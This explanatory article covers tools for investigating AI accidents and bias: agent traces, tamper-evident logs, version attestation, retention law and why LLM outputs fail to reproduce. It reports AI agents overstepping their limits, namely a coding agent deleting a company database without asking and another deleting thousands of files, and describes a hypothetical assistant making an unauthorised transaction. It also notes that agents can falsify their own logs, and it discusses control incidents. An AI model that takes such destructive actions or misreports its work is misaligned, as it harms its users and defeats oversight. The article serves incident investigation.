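# Diagnosing AI accidents and biased outputs: tools for explanation, replay and redress

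## What the tools are for and what they must do

Diagnosing an AI failure means finding out what a system did, why it did it, and whether the people it harmed or treated unfairly can have the result corrected. The work draws on accident investigation, digital forensics, statistics and research into how AI models work internally. It covers systems ranging from credit-scoring formulas to automated vehicles and language models that operate other software. In this field, an *accident* is harm or a near miss caused by behaviour that the system's developer and operator did not intend. *Bias* is a systematic difference in outputs between groups of people that the purpose of the decision does not justify.

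### Two cases

In April 2026 PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its customer database in nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the coding assistant Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data during a routine task without asking anyone. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The assistant had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and sent it to Railway with a deletion command. The token had the widest permissions Railway offers. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the older programming interface that received this command deleted the data immediately.

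In the other case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness too low. The firm gave her the score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the firm had reached the score, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). *ECJ*, an article on the German technology site Heise, reports that the information she did obtain pointed to very good creditworthiness. The European court ruled in her case in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment.

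Both cases raise the same four questions, though the answers lie in different places.

- *What happened?* For PocketOS, this means the order of files read, commands sent and replies received. Even the fate of the backups was in dispute: the company's founder, Jer Crane, reported that they had gone too, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies. For the phone customer, it means which facts about her went into the calculation and what came out.
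- *Why?* Something led the assistant to treat deletion as a fix for a credentials problem. Something in the customer's data, or in the formula, produced a low score.
- *Would it happen again?* Railway has since made deletions through that interface reversible for 48 hours. This limits the damage from a repeat and leaves open how often an assistant would send the command. Five months later another coding assistant deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, but a resemblance between two accidents does not establish a common cause. The phone customer would want to know whether the same data would yield the same score next month, and whether other people like her get it too.
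- *Who can contest it?* PocketOS was a customer of the companies involved and could argue about fault. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, as the news site Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The phone customer had to go to court to learn how a firm outside her phone contract had scored her.

### Models, tokens and agents

A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, with details learned from data rather than set by a programmer's rules. Its *weights* are the numbers that training fixes. A simple credit score may have a few dozen weights, and a large language model may have billions. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes one input. Every user of a given model version shares the same weights, but each case produces its own activations, which are usually discarded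 once the output is ready.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. (These are unrelated to the access token at PocketOS.) From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step. That draw is one reason the same question can get different answers. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text before the answer or action. It consists of tokens like any other output, so reading it is not the same as inspecting activations, and it may or may not reflect what determined the answer.

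An *agent* is a model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and feeds back the result, and the model continues from there. An agent's *trace* is the ordered record of what it read, its reasoning, the tools it called and the results it received during a run. At PocketOS, the deletion command was only text until the surrounding software sent it to Railway, so an investigator has to examine both the model that produced the command and the permissions that let it take effect.

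### Interpretability, explainability and reproducibility

*Interpretability* methods examine a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its outputs. *Explainability* methods give a person understandable reasons for an output, with or without looking inside the model. *Reproducibility* means that another party can obtain the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, from the same system and input.

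The credit case shows how the three differ. A Viennese court appointed an expert to say what the scoring firm had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to the customer on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. A reader with the formula can see how the model works, which is interpretability in its easiest form. Someone who also has the customer's values can recompute her score and check whether it matches, which is reproducibility. To let the customer check the firm's answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

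None of this is an explanation she could use. Merely handing over an algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling. It suggests telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The firm's remark about equal weighting was short and readable, but she couldn't use it to verify anything.

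For the agent, interpretability would mean examining the activations just before the deletion command, for example to learn whether the model internally distinguished live customer data from a test copy. Reproducibility would mean rebuilding the machine with the same files and instructions and a dummy database, then running the task many times. A plain explanation for Crane could be that a powerful token was stored on the disk, the interface carried out deletions immediately, and the model's output treated deletion as a repair.

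Crane also has the agent's own explanation, which lists the safety rules it broke and includes the line "I guessed instead of verifying", quoted in Computing. This is among the weakest evidence in the case. A language model generated it after the event, in reply to a question that presupposed fault, and it would be just as plausible if something else had determined the command. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it names what actually determined the output, and establishing it takes separate tests.

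Authors use these terms differently. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, notes that some people reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's behaviour over all its inputs and "explainability" for one person's case. The definitions above distinguish the terms by method rather than by audience.

### Where the demand for such tools came from

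The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, at a time when AI companies were publishing ethics principles that outsiders could not check. Its central idea was the *verifiable claim*, a falsifiable statement that can be assessed using evidence and argument. The report aimed to help people answer questions such as whether a regulator could trace the steps that led to an accident with an autonomous vehicle. Two of its ten recommendations directly concern diagnosis. One called on standards bodies to work with academia and industry to develop requirements for audit trails, the traceable logs of a system's operation, in safety-critical uses. The other called on AI developers and funders to support interpretability research focused on risk assessment and auditing.

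The co-authors chose that focus because interpretability research was then most developed in explaining individual predictions of image-recognition models, which is fairly far from what an auditor needs. They also worried that a clear explanation of an unclear system would create unwarranted trust. They wanted any method to give its user enough insight and to represent the model faithfully, but conceded that faithfulness is hard to check. There is no correct answer to compare an explanation with, since anyone who could already predict a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need the method.

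A year later, in the *Science* paper *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) summarised and updated the report and made the request more specific. They wanted more effort on explaining accidents and systemic biases in particular. They asked for common standards suited to each domain, such as standards for faithfully explaining why a model's predictions differ between populations, and for tests that measure compliance. Where the context demands high interpretability, they wanted researchers to build models that are interpretable from the start and still perform well. They also asked for a stronger form of reproducibility than the one above, in which external teams can recreate and interrogate a system to verify its developer's claims. They observed that much of the public knowledge of AI harms came from academics and journalists with limited access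 to the systems they studied.

Both texts predate coding agents with access to a company's servers, and they are better evidence of what people wanted than of what exists today. People still group accidents with biases, as these texts do, which makes it easy to miss that the two need different kinds of inquiry.

### One event or many cases

An accident investigator wants to know which step led to the next, and what would have happened if one of them had been different, for example if there had been no token on the disk or the permissions had been narrower. The investigator therefore needs the state of the system at the time. General-purpose interpretability and explainability techniques seldom supply it, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The designers of these techniques usually meant them to explain model behaviour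 in general settings, and gave little thought to preserving evidence or reconstructing a particular past incident.

Randomness also makes single events harder to diagnose. Suppose an agent in a given situation sends a destructive command once in 1,000 runs. An investigator who reruns the situation 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the command (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to reproduce the command therefore doesn't rule out that the agent sent it. The trace of the original run shows what happened that time, however rare it was.

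Bias is a pattern across many cases, so it can't be seen in a single file. Suppose a lender refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 150 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from another. The second group has about 50 extra refusals, but the individual files don't show which of the 150 those are. The gap is also hard to detect in a small sample. With 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would produce two refusals and three, a difference that chance easily explains. An investigator therefore needs either many outputs or a *paired test*, which changes only one attribute of a case, such as the applicant's name, and compares the two outputs.

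Measuring a gap does not show what causes it. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. One person may also need both kinds of inquiry. The Austrian customer needs her data and the formula to answer her question about her own score. If she suspected that the formula disadvantages women, she would also need other people's scores.

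### Who can see what

How far any inquiry gets depends on what the investigator can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three access levels:

- *White-box access* means the model's weights, its training data and the configuration that produced it. The model's owner usually has this.
- *Grey-box access* means logs, prompts, the documents the system looked up and the record of an agent's commands, without the weights or training data. A company that deploys someone else's model is typically here. It is the most common position, and the one from which people most often first detect an incident.
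- *Black-box access* means inputs, outputs and other outwardly visible behaviour. Regulators and outside response teams tend to start with this and depend on cooperation for more.

Definitions of "grey-box" vary across the literature. Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to a model's internals, such as some activations, and classify documentation and deployment details separately as "outside-the-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition is more useful for investigating incidents because it includes deployment logs, which an affected company is likely to hold. Real access is patchier than in either scheme. An investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the instructions the model was running under.

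Dehghantanha and Homayoun show the consequences with an invented incident, in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider can link the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm can show, with medium confidence, that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show that the assistant systematically misbehaves, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the material it retrieved. The example does not test their argument, and the workflow they build on it has not yet been tried on a body of real investigations.

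Researchers disagree about how useful black-box access is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum any auditor should have, because querying a system repeatedly is easy, the method works whatever is inside the system, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Some months earlier, Casper and colleagues had stressed its limits, arguing that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, that queries cannot separate the model from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress that after an accident, the provider may have updated or retired the model without notice, so that queries reach a different system from the one that did the harm. Investigators lack *version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings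 and data that produced it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The Austrian customer had less than black-box access, because she had only one output and could not submit a second input for comparison.

### The tasks and their tools

An investigation can involve nine tasks, and few investigators have the access for all of them.

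| Task | Evidence it needs | Kind of tool | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Inputs, outputs, commands, settings and model version at the time | Event recorders, logs, agent traces | Grey-box |
| Get the same output again | Saved input and state, exact model version | Controlled reruns, version attestation | Grey-box; black-box if the version is still available |
| Reconstruct an accident | Time-ordered logs, sensor data or traces | Timelines that align several records | Grey-box |
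| Test a suspected cause | A saved run that can restart with one thing altered | Replay | Grey-box |
| Trace a failure into the model or its training | Weights, activations, training data | Interpretability methods, methods that link outputs to training examples | White-box |
| Measure a bias | Outputs for many people, or for matched pairs | Group statistics, paired tests | Black-box |
| Find a bias's source | Training data, input factors, model internals | Causal analysis, interpretability methods | Grey-box or white-box |
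| Explain one decision | The person's data, the output, the model or the ability to query it | Feature attribution (dividing a score among its inputs), "what if" comparisons | Any level |
| Contest it and obtain a remedy | The explanation and the records behind it | Disclosure requests, human review, appeals | Whatever the law or the company grants |

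## Recording what an investigator will need

Keeping records comes before the other tasks because much of the evidence exists only briefly. The assistant that deleted PocketOS's database finished in seconds, and no investigator can later collect what the software around it did not save. A company therefore has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong, and what it should keep depends on the system.

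### What to save

An automated vehicle turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, predicts their movements, plans a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. An error at any of these stages can cause a crash. If the cameras captured a pedestrian but the object list left her out, perception failed. If the list included her and the planned path still ran through her position, the fault lies in prediction or planning. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the car stored the sensor data and the output of each stage, including the commands. They also need a record of the software and map versions and of whether a person or the system was driving.

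Sensor data is bulky. One high-definition camera produces about 190 megabytes a second before compression (1920 × 1080 pixels, three bytes each, 30 times a second). A common solution is for the car to record to a rolling buffer, where new data overwrites the oldest, and to save the contents permanently only when something such as an impact triggers it. A near miss may not trigger a save, so the recording of it can be lost.

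Records for a credit or hiring model take up far less space, but it's easy to save the wrong thing. The application form may contain a date of birth while the formula receives an age band, so the lender has to keep the values that entered the formula. It also has to keep a copy of any outside data it used, such as a credit bureau's file, which may be different a week later. The rest of the record is the model version, the score, the cut-off in force that day and any change a member of staff made. If a hiring tool ranks applicants, the employer has to keep the whole list, because one candidate's rank depends on who else applied. Lenders and employers also need these records for every applicant, because an investigator can't detect a gap between groups from complainants' files alone.

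For a language-model agent the list is longer:

| Item | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, beyond the product name | Which model produced the command |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the developer or deploying company places before the user's request | Whether the instructions allowed the action |
| Full context | All the text the model received at each step, in order | Whether the relevant rule or fact was in front of the model |
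| Retrieved documents | Copies of the texts as they stood at that moment | Whether a false or malicious document played a part |
| Sampling settings | The numbers that govern the random draw of tokens | How likely the same output would be in a rerun |
| Tool calls and results | Exact commands, replies and error messages | What the agent did and whether it worked |
| Timestamps | Times from synchronised clocks | Which event came before which |

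The agent's permissions belong on the list too, since a trace alone would not show why Railway's system accepted the deletion command at PocketOS.

The natural place to record all this is the *harness*, the ordinary software that runs an agent's loop. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, points out that every context passes through the harness on the way to the model, and every tool call passes through it before execution. Saving the full context needn't take much space. If an agent takes 100 steps and its context grows evenly to 100,000 tokens, storing the whole context at every step means storing about 5 million tokens, or some 20 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing only what each step added takes 0.4 megabytes and loses nothing, provided the harness also records any text it removed or summarised.

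### Recorders in vehicles and robots

Cars already carry an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data around an impact, though engineers designed it for crashes with human drivers. United States rules (49 CFR Part 563) make fitting one optional but specify what it must store, including speed, throttle, braking, seat-belt use and airbag timing. A change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds triggers the recording. The rules originally required five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second, and in December 2024 the US road safety regulator extended this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

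These recorders can show that a car braked 1.2 seconds before impact, but not what the driving software had detected. A car that hits a pedestrian may also lose too little speed to trigger a recording.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's input, requires a second device called *data storage for automated driving*. It logs each activation and deactivation of the system, each request that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. Each entry includes the date, the time and, where relevant, the reason. The device also stores the version of the regulated software. The log shows whether the driver or the system was driving, which is often the first point in dispute. However, the timestamps need only be accurate to one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. The log also contains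 no images or lists of the objects the system detected.

California's vehicle code comes closer to requiring the data an investigator of the driving software would want. An autonomous vehicle must have a separate mechanism that captures, in read-only form, the automated system's sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This data shows what was there to detect, but not how the software interpreted it. To find that out, the investigator must get the manufacturer's own logs or rerun the same software on the recording.

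In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry a device like an aircraft's flight data recorder that continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal states. The recorder is meant to let people find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so who is responsible. It makes no ethical judgments itself. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and care facilities.

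Recording internal states works best when a robot's controller uses explicit rules, because the recorder can store which rule fired. A neural network has no such rules to record, only activations, which investigators must interpret before they can use them to explain anything.

### How quickly evidence disappears

Digital investigators have long collected the most short-lived evidence first. RFC 3227, an internet engineering guideline from 2002, sets out the usual sequence for computers, from processor state and memory to disks and archives. In August 2026 Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed an equivalent *order of volatility* for AI systems, running from the shortest-lived evidence to the most durable:

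1. *Accelerator memory* holds the activations and other working data on the chips that run the model. New work can overwrite it within a single request. Recovery usually depends on instruments that someone installed before the incident.
2. *The assembled context window* is the complete text the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved material. Unless software logs it, it usually disappears with the request.
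3. *Network traffic and tool calls in transit* are recoverable only if a capture tool was running at the time.
4. *Host memory* contains the state of the serving software and the agent's framework. Investigators can copy it with existing methods, but current tools are poor at decoding the AI-specific parts.
5. *Serving logs* list requests, responses and routing decisions. They are easy to copy if they exist, and often the problem is that nobody switched them on.
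6. *The retrieval store* is the document collection that the system searches. It survives, but its contents change as people add, remove and re-index documents.
7. *Saved agent traces and agent memory* survive where the harness records them.
8. *Weights and checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training) are stable, but only their holder can examine them.
9. *Training data and the record of how the developer built the model* last longest and are often the best evidence of corrupted training. They usually stay with the developer.

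The sequence is proposed without measured decay times, and company policy can change it. If a provider stores no prompts or outputs, its log of them disappears as fast as the context window. But a customer's archived log can outlast a retired model.

Losing the accelerator's memory also matters less than its place at the top suggests, because someone with the exact weights and the exact text can compute nearly the same activations again. In a model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, saving those activations alone for 100,000 tokens would take about 131 gigabytes, compared with 0.4 megabytes for the text. Saving the context and keeping the weights therefore preserves most of what the chips held, but only for an investigator who has access to both.

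Gathering these records is hard because different parties hold them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that short-lived evidence is often available only to those who prepared to capture it, while the provider usually holds the durable evidence that can best explain a cause. The party harmed first is therefore often least able to get that durable evidence. This is most true when the fault lies in training. At PocketOS, however, some of the most useful evidence concerned the token's permissions and Railway's immediate-deletion rule, and neither required access to the weights of Claude Opus 4.6.

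The order also conflicts with the need to stop a misbehaving agent quickly during an emergency. The quickest way is to kill its process and wipe its machine, which destroys the host memory and any log stored only there. Responders don't have to choose between stopping the agent and keeping its records if the harness has already been sending those records to another computer.

### One incident, three collections of evidence

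Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the scheme to their hypothetical financial assistant, which steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The assistant has a system prompt, a store of reference documents, records of customers' past interactions and a tool that executes transactions subject to automated policy checks. Possible causes of the failures include corrupted training examples, a bad reference document, instructions hidden in an input, a model update and a weakness in the transaction controls.

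| Party | What it can collect | What it can preserve | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firm | Serving logs, prompts, customer history, reference documents, tool calls, results of policy checks | A frozen copy of the document store and exported traces, with hashes and times | Weights and training data |
| Model provider | Deployed weights, fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt the model) and training settings, as well as deployment and runtime evidence | Signed copies of the weights and data | Little, if it kept the material |
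| Regulator | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | Transcripts and the version names that others report | Everything else, unless the provider cooperates |

The firm can show from its records that the policy checks ran as configured. That narrows the search, but the firm can't examine the training examples that the provider eventually identifies as the likely source. When the firm reports the incident, it combines its own reconstruction with the provider's findings and grades each claim separately. Claims about the behaviour seen from outside get the lowest grade, because the model has since changed.

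The arrangement depends on the provider's cooperation, and an affected firm has no standard procedure for demanding such evidence. A provider that caused the fault also has a reason to blame someone else. The clients who lost money are not among the three investigators and would have only their own conversations and account statements, which is less than the regulator has.

### Showing that a record is unchanged

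A saved file is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. The standard protection is a *hash*, a short code that a mathematical function computes from the file. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

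An investigator uses hashes to maintain a *chain of custody*, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it:

1. The collector copies the file, computes its hash and writes down the time, the source and the method.
2. The collector signs the hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
3. At every transfer, the recipient recomputes the hash, compares it with the recorded one and adds a name and time to the history.
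4. Analysts work on copies and leave the original alone.
5. Anyone who later doubts the evidence recomputes the hash once more.

Each entry in a growing log can include the hash of the entry before it. The hash of entry 40 then depends on the text of entry 40 and the hash of entry 39, so a change to entry 12 breaks every later link. In *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) describes an open-source tool that applies this method to AI agents, so that the company running an agent cannot edit the agent's log undetected and the customer can verify it.

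Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. Regularly depositing the newest hash with an outsider makes such a change detectable, because the recomputed chain would no longer match the deposit. Hashes cannot reveal events that the software never recorded, or show that an entry was true when it was written. Agents can falsify records, so logs need protection from the system they describe, such as storage that the agent has no permission to write to.

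### Showing which model produced an output

An investigator can use a file hash to check that a transcript has not changed, but not to identify the model that produced it. Providers often identify models by name, and they can keep the same name after changing the system prompt, adding a safety filter or updating the weights. In the financial example, the regulator preserves the reported version names and then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

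A rerun is hard to interpret after a silent update. If the assistant now recommends sound products, the update may have removed the fault, or the fault may be rare and not have appeared this time. If it still recommends the fraudulent one, the investigator has evidence only about the current model and has to assume that the old one worked the same way. Once the provider retires the model, outsiders can't rerun the case even on the updated version. The provider may still have the old weights and could restore access to them, but not after deleting them.

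Version attestation would fill this gap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want it to cover the state of the document store and the serving conditions as well as the model and its settings, but they leave the mechanism open. One possible design uses the tools above:

1. Before release, the provider computes a hash of the weights and another of the configuration, including the system prompt and filters.
2. With each output, the server issues a receipt containing those two hashes, hashes of the input, the retrieved documents and the output, and the time. The provider signs it.
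3. The customer stores the receipt beside the output.
4. After an incident, an investigator asks for the model and recomputes its hash. A match shows that this is the model named on the receipt.

Anyone relying on a signed receipt still has to trust the provider that the server ran the model named in it. Some server chips can measure the software loaded onto them and sign that measurement with a key built into the hardware, which shifts part of the trust from the provider to the chipmaker. A receipt is also little help in rerunning a model if the provider has deleted the weights, so attestation must be paired with a promise to keep retired models for some period. Even rerunning exactly the same model may not reproduce the output, because sampling and the numerical details of the computation can vary.

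### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest logging duties, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include most hiring tools and most systems for scoring individuals' credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to keep logs for a similar six-month minimum.

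None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply to credit, hiring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery or medical devices from 2 August 2028. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle legislation.

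The text leaves much of what to log up to the provider, with a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A hiring system's event log could still omit the values an investigator needs to recompute a score. A general coding assistant like the one at PocketOS does not become high-risk just because it can delete a database.

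The most specific official text on agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" has been the federal government's term for AI since an executive order of September 2026. The agencies wrote the ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

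One practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance covers reconstructing what agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing root causes and reporting after the event. Another recommendation is to route an agent's network access through a monitored gateway. This is a security measure, but it also gives investigators a place to capture tool calls in transit.

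NIST, NSA and CISA use the term *control incident* when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight. They exclude actions that an attacker directed, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page. Investigators therefore need the full context to apply the definition. If a company saved only the agent's commands, they couldn't tell whether the agent had read such a page first. The agencies also define near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The think tank GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses too.

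On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed and what the system did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Their sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. The guidance creates no new legal obligation and prescribes no method of record-keeping, so a company's reason to follow it is to look well run if prosecutors ever investigate.

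### The case against keeping everything

Full records contain what people typed, including medical details, passwords and other people's names. A large archive of them attracts thieves and may tempt employers to misuse it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. EU vehicle rules also bar crash recorders from storing the last four digits of a car's identification number. This protects drivers' privacy, but investigators then need other evidence to tie crash data to a particular car.

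Some customers avoid the risk through *zero data retention*, under which the model provider does not store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that vary by provider. Robinson reports that, under the Justice Department memo, prosecutors should examine whether choices like this one were reasonable and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital could reasonably refuse to leave patients' data with a provider and still keep an encrypted trace on its own servers. A company that keeps no copy anywhere has a weaker case, especially if its agents can move money.

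Short retention periods are a problem because harm is often discovered late. OpenAI's published default retention period for its API is 30 days, according to Darinor. Hoefer recounts that a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic detected it only in late September. After a delay that long, a customer who relied on a provider's 30-day copy would have had nothing left to examine.

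Six months is also short for a legal dispute. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's finding for the phone customer and the European ruling in her case. In the United States, federal rules require lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months and private employers to keep hiring records for one year. California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years since October 2025. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a person can generally sue over a defective product for up to ten years after it went on sale. A company that deletes its logs lawfully can therefore leave a later claimant, or itself, without evidence.

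A company may also prefer to write less down to protect its secrets. System prompts, scoring formulas and training data may be valuable to competitors, and a frank report of what engineers knew is useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out. Even when a court can order disclosure, it cannot recover files the company has deleted.

A workable compromise is to set retention periods by the type of record and the possible harm. A lender could keep the few hundred bytes of data behind each credit decision for as long as a claim is possible. A software company could delete routine agent traces after some months but automatically preserve any run that changed permissions, deleted data or moved money. Deleting a record's contents and keeping only its hash saves space, and the hash can authenticate a copy found elsewhere, but nobody can reconstruct the contents from the hash.

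## Getting the same output again

An investigator with a complete record can run the case again in any of three ways, which support different conclusions. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model refuses one. If the lender still has the model's weights, it can run the saved application through the same model. If the lender rents the model from a provider, an investigator can send the application to whatever version the provider is running now. A developer with the training data can also train a new model and see how it treats the application.

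| Task | What it requires | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the stored model | Weights, full input, settings, matching software and hardware | Whether this model produces the recorded output, and how often | That the output was correct, or why the model produced it |
| Query the provider's model later | The saved input and an account | How the service treats the case today | How it treated the case on the day of the decision |
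| Train the model again | Training data, code and settings | Whether the training method reliably leads to this outcome | What the original model computed |

Recomputing a simple score is easy, and a mismatch means someone has the wrong values, the wrong formula or an altered score. The usual obstacle is lack of access. Houston teachers, for example, went to court over performance scores they could not recompute. Language model outputs are harder to reproduce because the same weights and the same input can still give two different answers.

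### Why identical requests get different answers

Part of the variation comes from the random draw of tokens. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely ones. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Above zero, it draws using numbers calculated from a starting value, the *seed*, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. On most servers, though, the output can still vary between runs at temperature zero or with the same logged seed.

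The reason begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The order of a calculation can then change its result:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits, so 0.1 + 1e20 rounds to 1e20 and the 0.1 is lost. Subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Language models usually store numbers in 16-bit formats, which are much less precise, and they add up thousands of products for every token.

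If the order of addition never changed, the rounding would be the same each time. The order can change because the *batch* changes, which is the group of users' requests that a server processes together for efficiency. Many engineers thought the cause was that the parallel processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but Horace He rejected that explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The operations that generate text don't depend on which processor finishes first, and repeating one on the same data gives the same digits every time.

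A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, and how it divides up its additions depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request arrives alone, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, both processors have enough work without sharing, so one of them computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, even though it includes nothing from other users' texts.

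Such a difference changes the text only where two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with 0.499, so a tiny shift reverses their order. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the shifts in four models and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text and the answers can diverge.

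To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs chosen at random had less than an 8 per cent chance of matching. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

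Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference did no harm. The risk is greater with a long chain of thought, because a rounding difference that changes an early token can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially sensitive for this reason, and that changing the number or version of the graphics chips also changes responses.

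Even a perfect log of one customer's request may not be enough for an investigator to reproduce the output exactly. On an ordinary server, the output also depends on how many other requests are in the batch at each step, which the customer cannot see.

### What exact repetition costs

Kernels vary the order of addition to run faster, so fixing the order slows the chip down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a server that normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers needed 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, cut throughput by 24 to 36 per cent. The mode also slowed users who didn't need it. With 11 requests running together, the server's output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of the 11 needed an exactly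 repeatable answer.

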